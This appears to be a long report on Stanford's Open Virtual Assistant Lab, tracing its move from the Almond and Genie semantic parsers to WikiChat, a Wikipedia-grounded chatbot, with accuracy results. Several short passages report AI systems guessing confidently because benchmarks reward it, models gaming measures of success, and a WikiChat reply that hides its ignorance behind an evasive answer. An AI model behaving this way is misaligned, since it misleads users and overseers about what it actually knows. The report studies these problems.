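# Stanford's Open Virtual Assistant Lab: from semantic parsers to language models grounded in trusted sources

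## What did OVAL build before large language models, and what did it mean by a trustworthy assistant?

Monica Lam, a professor of computer science at Stanford University since 1988, directs the Stanford Open Virtual Assistant Lab (OVAL). The lab's first large project was Almond, an open-source assistant that took commands in ordinary English and carried them out on a person's devices and web accounts. From 2023, the lab's papers focused on large language models and how to keep their answers factual.

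A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, which enables it to converse and follow instructions. It sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it states something false or unsupported as fact. Grounding means making a system's answers depend on a specified outside source, such as a text collection or a database. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. Almond was instead built around a semantic parser, a program that translates a sentence into a formal language a computer can execute.

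Giovanni Campagna, Almond's principal developer, recalled in *What's Next for Stanford University Open-Source Virtual Assistant Almond* (2020) that the assistant began in spring 2015 as a class project called Sabrina. The team aimed to build a distributed version of IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a web service that links apps through simple rules. They soon saw that they needed a formal language for everything the assistant could do, and a parser to translate people's sentences into that language.

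### Privacy and competition

An assistant sits between its user and all of the user's online services. Campagna, Ramesh and colleagues (2017) argued in *Almond* that it will therefore see all of that person's data and influence which companies they deal with. They thought it unwise to hand bank accounts and medical records to a company that owns its users' data, and they feared that one proprietary assistant might come to dominate, as one search engine had.

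The Sloan Foundation, which funded a prototype, put the combined market share of Amazon and Google at 95 percent. It also warned that an assistant's owner has unusual power to shape what people come to know, because an assistant gives one answer while a search engine returns a page of results. The concern was that a company with something to sell might manipulate users, not yet that the software might make things up.

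Lam argued for privacy at greatest length in *Autonomy and Privacy with Open Federated Virtual Assistants*, a research proposal that seems to date from late 2018. It describes a hypothetical asthma patient, Bob, whose assistant runs on a server in his home. Bob tells it to record his location whenever he uses his inhaler. His doctor asks it to report if his lung readings fall below a threshold, and Bob agrees. His father learns Bob's location only if Bob goes to hospital. No outside company sees any of the data. "Federated" means that each person runs an assistant or picks a host for it, and the assistants share only what their owners allow.

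The obstacle to competition was the cost of training data. Companies trained their assistants on large numbers of real sentences, and experts had to label each one with its meaning. Amazon's Alexa business employed more than 10,000 people, according to *An Open-Source Challenger to Popular Virtual Assistants* (2020), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The sentences came from paid workers or from recordings of customers, so annotation was a privacy problem as well as expensive. A lab that could generate its own training sentences would not need to record customers.

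The lab later expanded the plan into a "World Wide Voice Web". As Stanford HAI's *Will the Future of the Internet Be Voice?* described it, each organization would publish a voice agent on its own website, and any assistant could reach it, much as any browser can open any page. Lam hoped the scheme would also serve people who cannot read and support languages that are unprofitable for Amazon or Google.

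The lab designed Almond to meet these aims. Thingpedia, a public encyclopedia that any developer could add to, held the code for operating each device or web service and sentences people might use to ask for it. ThingSystem, an open-source program on the user's phone or home server, kept the passwords and personal data. Almond translated each command into a short program in ThingTalk, the lab's own formal language, and ThingSystem ran the program. By 2017 students in a class had contributed most of Thingpedia's entries, which covered 45 working devices and services with 187 functions between them.

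The privacy protections had gaps. Phones lacked the memory to run the parser, so an anonymous web service translated the sentences, and the words of a command left the phone even when the data stayed on it. Thingpedia also stored users' anonymized commands to suggest to other people and to use for training.

In a test with 13 computer science students, Almond turned 40 percent of what they typed into the right program. For another 27 percent, it found the right function but got the details wrong. Almond asked for confirmation before acting, but its confirmation sentences sometimes left the students unsure whether it had interpreted their commands correctly. They were happy to type commands for reminders and notifications but preferred menus for posting to social media or programming a security camera or a lock.

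When the lab wrote about trust in this early work, it focused mostly on who held the data and whose interests the assistant served. The students had a more basic concern about whether the assistant would do what they had asked.

### How Genie turned sentences into programs

Almond's parser was its weak point because it lacked training data. *Genie* (Campagna, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presented a toolkit for producing that data cheaply. The existing shortcut was to have a computer generate one stiff sentence for each program, pay crowdworkers to reword it, and train on the rewordings. A parser built that way scored 95 percent on new paraphrases of the kind it had trained on, but only 48 percent when commands combined functions in unfamiliar ways and about 40 percent on realistic sentences. Training on more paraphrases of the same kind did not help.

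Genie kept the paraphrases but relied far more on synthesized data, which consists of sentence-program pairs that the computer generates.

1. Developers describe each skill in a library. An entry lists the skill's functions, with the name and type of every input and output. Some functions fetch data and others change something in the world. The 2019 tests used 44 skills with 131 functions.
2. Developers write templates. A primitive template pairs a phrase with a fragment of ThingTalk: "my Dropbox files", for instance, goes with the call that lists a Dropbox folder. A construct template joins fragments into a whole command. One puts the "when" clause at the start of the sentence, another puts it at the end.
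3. Genie samples combinations of templates. In about 25 minutes it produced 1.7 million sentences, covering some 78,000 distinct programs.
4. Crowdworkers reword a small sample in more natural English. This yielded 24,451 paraphrases, after software had thrown out obvious mistakes and other workers had checked the rest.
5. Genie swaps in new names and values (song titles, hashtags, people, currencies) from lists with 7.8 million entries, so that the parser does not simply memorize the few it has seen. The training set grew to 3.6 million sentences, of which paraphrases made up 19 percent.
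6. A neural network trains on the whole set for about ten hours on a single graphics processor. It learns to write out the program piece by piece, copying names and free text from the user's sentence.
7. In use, the parser translates a new sentence into ThingTalk. Almond can turn the program back into plain English for the user to confirm, and then runs it.

ThingTalk had to suit both the network and the user, so its designers kept it small. Every command has the form *stream ⇒ query ⇒ action*. The stream determines when the command runs, the optional query fetches data, and the action does something with the result. "Every day at 6am get the latest weather and email it to Bob" uses all three parts.

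Campagna and colleagues also gave an example that retweets everything from one account, that of PLDI, the programming-languages conference where they presented the paper:

`monitor (@com.twitter.timeline() filter author = @PLDI) ⇒ @com.twitter.retweet(tweet_id = tweet_id)`

The function `timeline` fetches tweets. The filter keeps those whose author is PLDI, and `monitor` turns the filtered list into a stream, so the program runs whenever a new matching tweet appears. There is no separate query because the stream already delivers the data. The action is `retweet`, and the expression in its brackets passes it the new tweet's identifier. A user could phrase this request in many ways, with the condition first or last, and all of them should produce the same program. ThingTalk ensures this by converting equivalent programs to a single standard form. When the researchers scrambled the order of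 parameters in training, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points.

On realistic commands Genie reached 62 percent. A parser trained on paraphrases alone reached 46 percent on the same commands, a gain that the paper's introduction gives as 15 points. Only an exact match counted, so a program with one wrong parameter failed. The test had two parts:

- For 227 of the sentences, crowdworkers looked at a cheat sheet of phrases for 15 skills, had it taken away, and then wrote commands they would find useful.
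- Another 113 came from descriptions of popular IFTTT rules, which the researchers edited into complete commands. Genie scored 63 percent on these.

This test is small, and the researchers made it easier by keeping only commands that Thingpedia's functions could carry out. In a similar exercise for the 2017 paper, 108 of 200 sentences were requests for something Almond could not do.

On the larger validation set, Genie was right 77 percent of the time when the program, apart from particular names and values, had appeared in training, and 30 percent of the time when it had not. Some of the difficulty came from vocabulary. Templates that combine "send" with "tweet" can't produce the word "retweet", so the network has to learn it from real speech. Only 68 percent of the validation outputs were correct, but 96 percent were valid ThingTalk, so more than a quarter of the time the parser produced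 a program that would run but do the wrong thing. This is not hallucination in the later sense, but in both cases the user sees no outward sign of the error.

### Cutting the human work further

Genie still needed crowdworkers and hand-written templates for every skill. The lab spent the next few years removing as much of this labor as it could.

*Schema2QA* (Xu, Campagna and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to questions about databases. It used about 800 general templates that work for any subject ("what is the *field* of the *table*"), so a developer only had to supply some phrases for each column. Crowdworkers paraphrased less than 2 percent of the synthesized sentences, and the training set contained no real questions. Across restaurants, people, movies, books and music, the parser translated about 70 percent of crowdworkers' questions into exactly the right query. On restaurant questions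 that people wrote without seeing the database's columns, it scored 60 percent, level with Google Assistant, 7 points behind Siri and 15 ahead of Alexa. That was a strong result for a university lab with no user data, especially since the researchers required an exactly correct query from their own system but only a correct answer from the others.

Schema2QA also guarantees a correct answer if the query and the data in the database are correct, which matters for the lab's later work. The system looks up facts and cannot invent them, but it can still misread a question and return a true answer to a different one.

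*AutoQA* (Xu, Semnani and colleagues, 2020) replaced the remaining manual work with BART, a pretrained language model far smaller than today's. BART found phrases for each database column and reworded the synthesized sentences. The resulting parser reached 62.9 percent accuracy with no human annotation or paraphrasing, compared with 69.3 percent with both. BART's rewordings often changed the meaning, so the researchers kept a rewording only if a parser trained solely on synthesized sentences could translate it back into the original program. Without this filter, accuracy on the development questions dropped by 18 points.

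Conversation was harder, because the meaning of a sentence depends on what came before. Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant and then says, "Do you have anything with Indian food?" If the assistant has just reported many cheap places, the user probably wants one that is both cheap and Indian. If it found none, the user is probably now willing to pay more. *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues with the Precise ThingTalk Representation* (Campagna, Semnani and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2022) extended ThingTalk to record the results and the assistant's replies as well as the user's requests.

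They trained the parser on about a million simulated dialogues and then on 168 real ones labeled by hand, 2 percent of the usual amount. It parsed 79 percent of individual turns exactly right. Most of that accuracy could be had from the real dialogues, since training on them alone gave 74 percent. Errors accumulate over a conversation, and the parser got a turn and every earlier turn in the dialogue right only 44 percent of the time. The researchers wrote that an agent built this way needed more research before deployment.

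### From Almond to Genie

Lam meanwhile wanted a product that people could use. In her fall 2020 course slides, *Democratizing Virtual Assistants*, she promised that by June 2021 there would be a privacy-preserving assistant with the ten most popular skills, an alternative for consumers "like Firefox". In November 2021 the lab changed the assistant's name from Almond to Genie, so that it and the toolkit shared one name. *Open-Source Virtual Assistant Almond Renamed Genie*, an article on the trade site Voicebot, connected the change with talk of a commercial product. By then, according to Stanford HAI, Genie could play music, podcasts and news, recommend restaurants, set timers and reminders, and control more than 700 kinds of home device.

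That December the lab showed Genie at an online event held by Home Assistant, an open-source project for running a smart home from a computer in the house. Genie ran on a modified Baidu speaker and on a Pi Zero, a very small, cheap computer, and both connected to a Genie server inside Home Assistant. This was close to what the 2017 paper had proposed, with the household's device data staying in the household. Home Assistant wrote in *Demo*, its post about the event, that Stanford was still working to make Genie "ready for general use". By then, Lam's target date had passed half a year earlier.

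It is unclear what happened to the voice assistant next, because no announcement of a general release or a shutdown has been found. By December 2025, it was not among the first four projects pinned to the lab's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. All four were tools built on large language models.

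## Why did the lab turn to large language models, and why did hallucination become its central problem?

The lab turned to large language models in 2022 and 2023, judging by its papers, talks and course pages. It seems never to have announced the change.

### Dating the turn

OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and wrote far more fluently than earlier language models. The lab was already using smaller models to help build parsers. In her fall 2020 slides, Lam imagined a "Talking Wikipedia" that would answer general questions in every language, so the idea of conversing with Wikipedia came before the lab's work on LLMs.

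The lab's published work changed little for two years. Its last ThingTalk dialogue paper came out in May 2022. Stanford OVAL's *Publications* lists a smart-home project, HomeView, from that fall and papers on multilingual dialogue as late as July 2023.

Teaching changed sooner. The fall 2022 description of Lam's course on virtual assistants survives in a third-party catalogue, Cogak's *CS 224V Conversational Virtual Assistants with Deep Learning*. It describes models such as GPT-3 as "remarkably fluent" but "prone to hallucinations", and the course was meant to study how to "tame" them. Stanford's fall term starts in September and ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so the lab was probably concerned about hallucination before then. Most of the course topics, including semantic parsing and federated privacy, still belonged to the old programme.

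The titles of Lam's talks, which Stanford OVAL lists on its home page, show the same shift. In November 2022 she gave a keynote on "Taming Neural Language Models into Trustworthy Conversational Virtual Assistants". In April 2023 she gave a talk titled "Controlling and Grounding Large Language Models for Conversational Assistants", and another with the same title in May.

That month the lab posted its first paper on WikiChat, a chatbot that checks its answers against Wikipedia. The paper's subtitle was "A Few-Shot LLM-Based Chatbot Grounded with Wikipedia" ("few-shot" means that the model works from a handful of examples in its instructions). By the fall, Lam and her student Sina Semnani were citing the paper with a subtitle that began "Combating hallucination". The version that Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) presented in December was titled *WikiChat: Stopping the Hallucination of Large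 Language Model Chatbots by Few-Shot Grounding on Wikipedia*. The new titles changed the paper's emphasis more than its argument, since the first version had already argued that users could not trust language models on recent or little-known topics.

Around the same time, the lab redefined itself. An older copy of its website, with no news after December 2023, already describes its products as "LLM-Augmented Cognition Systems". These systems connect LLMs to databases, compilers and other programs to combine the models' language skills with "the interpretability and reliability of software systems".

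In her 2025 opening lecture for the course *Conversational Virtual Assistants with Deep Learning*, Lam divides the material into work toward a general research assistant, from 2022 to 2025, and work toward a scientific one, from 2025 on. She applied these labels in retrospect, and in 2022 the lab was still teaching and publishing much of its earlier programme.

### Why change methods?

Lam and Semnani explained the lab's change of method in a fall 2023 lecture, *Knowledge Assistants Grounded on Free Text*. They said the traditional way to improve a language system was to train it on annotated examples, then improve the examples (by synthesizing more, for instance) or change the model. Genie had worked this way. They said LLMs had "out-run" that method and the standard tests that went with it. The lab's new method was to write a series of prompts, test and revise them, and only then train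 a smaller model to do the same work.

This change probably helped make hallucination the central problem, though the lab doesn't put it that way in any of its documents. Schema2QA drew every answer from a database, which gave it a protection that an LLM writing its own answers lacks.

The lab also wanted to use the models for more serious work. In her 2024 opening lecture, also titled *Conversational Virtual Assistants with Deep Learning*, Lam noted that ChatGPT had passed the US medical licensing exam and GPT-4 the bar exam, and asked whether such models could provide affordable medical and legal services. She answered "not yet". GPT-3 had named Germany as Europe's most populous country instead of Russia. It had also traced Melbourne's name to an invented Latin word, though the city is named after a British prime minister. Lam found that in July 2023 ChatGPT still made things up about obscure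 subjects "with details and conviction".

Lam and Semnani listed three kinds of information that cause trouble:

- **Little-known facts.** A model has seen too few mentions of them to reproduce them reliably.
- **Recent events.** They happened after the model's training ended.
- **Private information**, such as a patient's medical transcript. The model has never seen it.

More training data might help a model with some little-known facts, but it cannot include this morning's events or the contents of a confidential file.

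The lab's tests confirmed the first two points. When GPT-4 chatted without retrieval, Wikipedia supported 95 percent of its claims about widely viewed subjects, 56 percent about rarely viewed ones and 48 percent about recent ones. The last figure was bound to be low because the researchers chose recent subjects from after GPT-4's training. The errors were also hard to spot. In a small study of conversations about recent topics, people rated GPT-4 at 3.4 out of 5, although fewer than half of its claims were correct.

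### A speech centre without a prefrontal cortex

Lam explains her remedy by comparing a language model to the brain's speech centre, which produces language. People also have a prefrontal cortex, which plans, directs attention, works with long-term memory and inhibits impulses. Someone with damage there may "speak without thinking", as Lam puts it in her 2024 slides. A screenshot in those slides is dated October 13, 2022, so she may have been using the comparison before ChatGPT was released.

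In the lab's systems, ordinary software provides what Lam calls "executive control", the role of the prefrontal cortex in the brain. It follows a fixed procedure, looks things up in outside sources and calls the language model for small jobs, such as summarizing a short passage or splitting an answer into separate claims. Lam tells students not to let the model answer questions directly, "or it will hallucinate".

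Lam also argues that young children learn language through repetition, but adults learn a job largely by instruction. A call-centre worker can move to a different company without seeing millions of examples. She concludes that developers should work out how a careful person does a task and write those steps into a program, instead of hoping that a model will learn them in training.

In her 2025 lecture, Lam gives an example using OpenAI's o3 model. Asked for Benjamin Harrison's wife, the model named Caroline Harrison. Asked for Caroline Harrison's grandfather, it named George Scott. But when Lam combined the questions and asked for the grandfather of Benjamin Harrison's wife, it answered "Dr. John Witherspoon". A program that sent the model the two simple questions in turn would have avoided the contradiction.

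The comparison with the brain explains the design, but it is not evidence that language models cannot plan or check their own work. A program can require every claim to be checked, but in WikiChat a language model still makes the critical decision about whether the evidence supports the claim. Lam and Semnani rated automatic fact-checking "Not so good!" in 2023.

Newer models also do more of the planning themselves, and the lab has noticed. Stanford's schedule for the course lists a lecture on November 18, 2026, about how to build agents now that frontier models have advanced so far. Its questions include whether coding agents can handle general-purpose tasks and whether anyone can trust their results when models learn to game the measures of success.

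### Would a better model be enough?

In 2024, under the heading "Generative AI = Hallucination", Lam asked, "Can we just train a bigger/better LLM to eliminate hallucination?" A year later, she told students that it was "impossible" to get near 100 percent accuracy with models that predict the next word.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave mathematical support to part of this view. They studied base models, which have learned from a large body of text but not yet had further training as assistants. Their proof turns such a model into a judge of true and false statements:

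1. Take a set of plausible statements, of which some are valid (*V*) and the rest are errors (*E*).
2. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors.
3. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
4. Measure how often this judge is wrong.

The model's own rate of false statements must then satisfy

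*error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ*

Here *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is normally small for a base model. With birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if nothing in the training text separates the right date from the others, the judge makes many errors and the model must often state false dates.

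They also estimated how often such errors occur. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. It fits Lam's point about little-known facts well. But Lam blamed next-word prediction, while the proof applies to any model fitted closely to the patterns of its training text, whether or not it predicts the next word.

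A model could avoid stating falsehoods by always replying "I don't know", though it would then imitate its training text poorly. Later training could teach it to give that reply only when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to train models this way, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

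They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90 percent, the deduction is nine points. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*.

OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can decline to answer. It compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and declined to answer 52 percent. It therefore answered only 26 percent wrongly, about a third of the older model's errors.

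Results from 2026 support this. AA-Omniscience, a factual test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In June, the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) listed rates of 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 28 percent for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model has about twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2, so size alone does not prevent guessing.

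By November the best rate was far lower, at 4.2 percent. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported it for an unreleased Google model that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. If the updated test defines the rate as before, the model gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3 percent of all questions. That is hard to reconcile with the equation "Generative AI = Hallucination". But the model may also have left about half of the questions unanswered, and users would still need a source that contains those answers.

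Theoretical work gives the lab some further support. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also treats some baseline rate of hallucination as guaranteed, and adds that training and testing make it worse by rewarding confident answers. However, these arguments do not establish how many errors people will encounter in ordinary use.

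Language models are still inconsistent even on simple material. The best model scored 92.4 percent on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). As of December 2026, no model had reached Lam's goal of nearly 100 percent on that test, though this does not show that the goal is impossible.

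Lam was right that making models bigger would not be enough, but she underestimated how far training could reduce guessing. Her stronger argument is about missing information. Stanford's catalogue entry for the course *Conversational Virtual Assistants with Deep Learning* describes grounding as "necessary" for new, live, private and little-known data. A model without retrieval can at best indicate that it lacks such data. Retrieval does not eliminate guessing either, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

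### What happened to the earlier aims

The lab still pursued privacy, but in a narrower form. In 2020 Lam had called commercial assistants "ultimate surveillance tools" and wanted hers to run locally, but the most accurate version of WikiChat sent its users' conversations to GPT-4. Semnani and colleagues acknowledged that this was not private enough for many uses, and they trained a smaller model that an organization could run on its own computers. Federated privacy was a course topic in 2022, but the later catalogue entry leaves it out and mentions private data as something a model needs help to handle.

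The lab continued to release its work openly, including WikiChat's code and the smaller model. It still aimed to let people without AI expertise build assistants, which had been the purpose of the Genie toolkit. In 2025 Lam was presenting the lab's combined tools, again under the name Genie, as the prototype of a "public AI assistant".

Letting users check the system also remained important. Almond had translated its programs back into English so users could confirm them, and the lab's later assistant for Wikidata, a public database of facts, shows users its query in English along with the answer. The current page for Stanford's course *CS 224V Agentic AI* (2026) lists interpretable decision-making among its topics, though minimizing hallucination comes first.

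The campaign against voice monopolies faded. In 2020 Lam's rivals were Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. In her 2025 lecture, she named Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT as the products to improve on and complained that they hallucinate. Work on home devices faded too, and HomeView, from 2022, is the last smart-home paper on a publication list that runs to late 2025. The lab gave no reason for either change, but one likely reason is that an assistant for research depends far more on good sources than on access to home devices.

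## How does the lab tie a chatbot's answers to text, and how well does it work?

Retrieval-augmented generation is the simplest way to ground a chatbot in text, but OVAL judged it insufficient because the model isn't restricted to the retrieved text. When the search finds nothing useful or the source has no answer, the model makes one up.

As evidence, Semnani and colleagues cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which combined GPT-4 with web search. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had found in 2023 that the pages it retrieved supported only 58.7 percent of the facts it stated. Models could also learn to state unsupported facts from their training data, because the crowdworkers who wrote the standard training conversations were free to add facts from outside the passages.

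Commercial assistants still had trouble two years later. The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them about the news, as Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of the answers. In a later course lecture, *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lam and Semnani highlighted the study's findings that 19 percent of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors and that 13 percent of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

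The BBC repeated the study in May and June 2025 with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, using the free versions of the same four assistants. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a "significant issue" in 45 percent of answers across all the broadcasters. In the BBC's own share of the test, the figure was 37 percent, down from 51 percent. Poor sourcing affected 31 percent of answers and inaccuracy 20 percent. The assistants refused 0.5 percent of questions, down from 3 percent in the first round, which fits the lab's complaint that models seldom admit ignorance. Because a "significant issue" could also be missing context or added opinion, these figures are not comparable with the accuracy scores for the lab's own systems.

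The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). No later round seems to have appeared, and in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. The closest thing to an update is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current.

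### WikiChat's seven stages

WikiChat takes information from both Wikipedia and its language model, but it checks the model's claims before using them. Lam demonstrates this with a question about a 2023 film, "What do you think about the casting of Oppenheimer?"

1. Query: the model writes a search query and notes whether the user needs recent information, information from a certain year, or neither. A search program then fetches three short passages from Wikipedia.
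2. Summarize and filter: the model reads each passage separately and keeps only the relevant facts. Here it keeps two, that Cillian Murphy will play Robert Oppenheimer and that much of the cast signed on between September 2021 and April 2022.
3. Generate: the model also answers the question from memory, without seeing the passages. It replies that the director, Christopher Nolan, is known for meticulous casting, often uses well-known actors, and has chosen Tom Hanks and Michael Caine.
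4. Extract claims: the model splits this answer into four separate claims. Each must make sense by itself, so a phrase such as "last year" becomes a date.
5. Check each claim: the program fetches two passages for every claim, and the model decides whether they support it, refute it or do not settle the matter. Only supported claims survive. The two about Hanks and Caine are false, and WikiChat drops them.
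6. Draft: the model combines the surviving claims with the facts from stage 2.
7. Refine: the model scores the draft for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct use of time, then rewrites it. The final reply says that Nolan has cast Murphy in the title role, in keeping with his meticulous approach, and adds that the film will surely be excellent.

One reply takes about ten calls to the language model: five fixed ones, one for each retrieved passage and one for each claim.

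Dates caused particular trouble. In one of the lecture's examples, set in March 2023, a chatbot correctly says that the series *House of the Dragon* has won a Golden Globe. It later says that the series "is expected to win" the award in January 2023, apparently because it has also retrieved an article from before the ceremony. The lab responded by including the current date in every prompt.

WikiChat checks the model's claims at stage 5, and the model then writes the reply in stages 6 and 7 with no further check. This matters most when the search produces no relevant facts and none of the model's claims pass. The program then skips the draft and sends the sentence "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the refining stage, which adapts it to the conversation. With GPT-4, this happened in 1 percent of replies about widely viewed subjects and in nearly a fifth of replies about other subjects.

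The adapted sentence may no longer admit that WikiChat doesn't know the answer. A user asked whether the characters in the film *M3GAN* face any specific ethical dilemmas. WikiChat replied that the film does raise ethical questions about AI, but that it didn't want to spoil the plot. Semnani and colleagues present this as an example of WikiChat conceding that it doesn't know, but a reader would assume that it did. The lab's scoring may have encouraged such evasions, because "I don't know" lost points for being uninformative.

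### The 2023 tests

Older tests made chatbots look more accurate than they were because crowdworkers tended to talk about familiar subjects. In one such test, Meta's BlenderBot 3, which could search the web, had a factual error rate of only 2.1 percent. But in a conversation that Lam and Semnani show their students, it names the wrong winner of the 2023 Australian Open.

The lab therefore chose 60 Wikipedia articles as topics, 20 in each of three groups. "Head" topics were the most viewed articles, "tail" topics had fewer than 1,000 views, and "recent" topics were the most heavily edited articles of early 2023. GPT-4 played a curious user who had seen only the title and first sentence of the article, and each chatbot gave five replies per topic. Three crowdworkers then judged every claim against passages from Wikipedia. If the crowdworkers found too little evidence, the researchers searched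 the rest of Wikipedia themselves.

Factual accuracy is the percentage of a chatbot's claims that Wikipedia supports:

| System | Head | Tail | Recent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 94.9 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 66.1 |
| WikiChat with GPT-3.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 91.9 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| WikiChat with a distilled 7B model | 95.2 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
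| The same 7B model alone | 83.9 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 40.9 |
| Atlas, an earlier retrieval-based model | 90.6 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 |

WikiChat helped GPT-4 only a little on well-known topics and far more on obscure or recent ones. Stage 5 rejected 20 percent of GPT-4's own claims on well-known topics, 45 percent on obscure ones and 56 percent on recent ones. About 27 percent of the claims in the final replies still came from GPT-4's own text, after checking. That text is most useful for questions that no single passage answers, such as whether Apple will remain a major technology company.

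In the user study, 40 participants each chatted about a recent topic of their choice with either WikiChat or plain GPT-4, without knowing which. WikiChat's accuracy was 97.9 percent against 42.9 percent for GPT-4, but its average rating was only slightly higher, at 3.8 against 3.4. One person asked GPT-4 about *Reality*, an HBO film. GPT-4 described it as a thriller about a virtual-reality game, and when the user said they thought the film was about a whistleblower, GPT-4 placed the whistleblower inside the game. Six of WikiChat's users complained that it had not answered some of their requests directly, and the researchers found that Wikipedia lacked the information those people wanted.

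This checking was slow and expensive. With GPT-4, WikiChat took 26.6 seconds per reply, while GPT-4 alone took 5.8. A typical WikiChat reply cost about 70 cents, or 19.6 cents per claim, compared with about 2 cents for GPT-4 alone.

The lab's solution was distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The researchers ran simulated conversations on 750 other Wikipedia articles and recorded GPT-4's inputs and outputs at each stage. They then trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on about 37,500 of these examples. The small model still follows the pipeline and searches Wikipedia, but it doesn't write out its reasoning, and it drafts and refines in one step. It took 7.6 seconds per reply on a single graphics processor. Of its claims, 91.1 percent were supported, well above the rate for GPT-4 without Wikipedia but below the more than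 97 percent for GPT-4 running the pipeline. Lam and Semnani later told students that OpenAI's o1-mini was fast enough to run the pipeline without this training.

WikiChat won Wikimedia's Research of the Year award in 2024. The lab adapted it to other languages. Its public demonstration had received more than 35,000 questions by the time of the later lecture.

### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4 had no access to Wikipedia in these tests, so the gap between 66.1 and 97.3 percent combines the effects of looking things up and of WikiChat's particular design. A fairer test of the design would have given GPT-4 the same passages and asked it to answer in one step.

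The only baseline with retrieval was Atlas, a much smaller model. It was slightly more accurate than WikiChat with GPT-3.5 on both tail and recent topics, so careful prompting did not always beat a model trained to answer from retrieved text. But Atlas made only 1.4 claims per reply, compared with 3.5 for that version of WikiChat, and it often failed to address the question or copied from the passage. WikiChat's advantage over Atlas came at least as much from fuller, better-expressed replies as from fewer errors.

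The samples were also small. Each score for head, tail or recent topics comes from 20 simulated conversations, and only about 20 people talked to each chatbot in the user study. Chance could easily explain a difference of two or three points between systems, but not the much larger difference from GPT-4 on unfamiliar subjects. The tests covered general conversation in English, not medicine or law, the fields Lam had used to explain why accuracy mattered.

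A harder problem is that "factual" meant "supported by Wikipedia", which leaves out many true statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares two ways of checking biographies written by language models, one using web search and the other using the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Two training methods scored below the original model on the web check but above it on the Wikipedia check.

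GPT-4's claims may therefore have been true more often than its score suggests, and WikiChat probably discards some true claims. The effect should be smaller in the lab's tests than in the biography study, because the lab searched all of Wikipedia before ruling a claim unsupported.

Wikipedia can also be wrong. The 2023 paper assumed that it was factual, and the lab later tested part of that assumption. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that contradict other parts of the encyclopedia. Their program, CLAIRE, takes a fact, searches repeatedly for conflicting passages and explains any conflict to a person, who makes the decision.

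The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 were contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia, or 3.3 percent of the sample (99 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 5.0 percent). The true rate is probably higher, since CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. For example, one article correctly states that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a French dukedom in 1515, but a table in another article gives a date 23 years earlier, around the time he was born. In a larger collection of contradictions, more than half involved numbers, and many of those were off by one.

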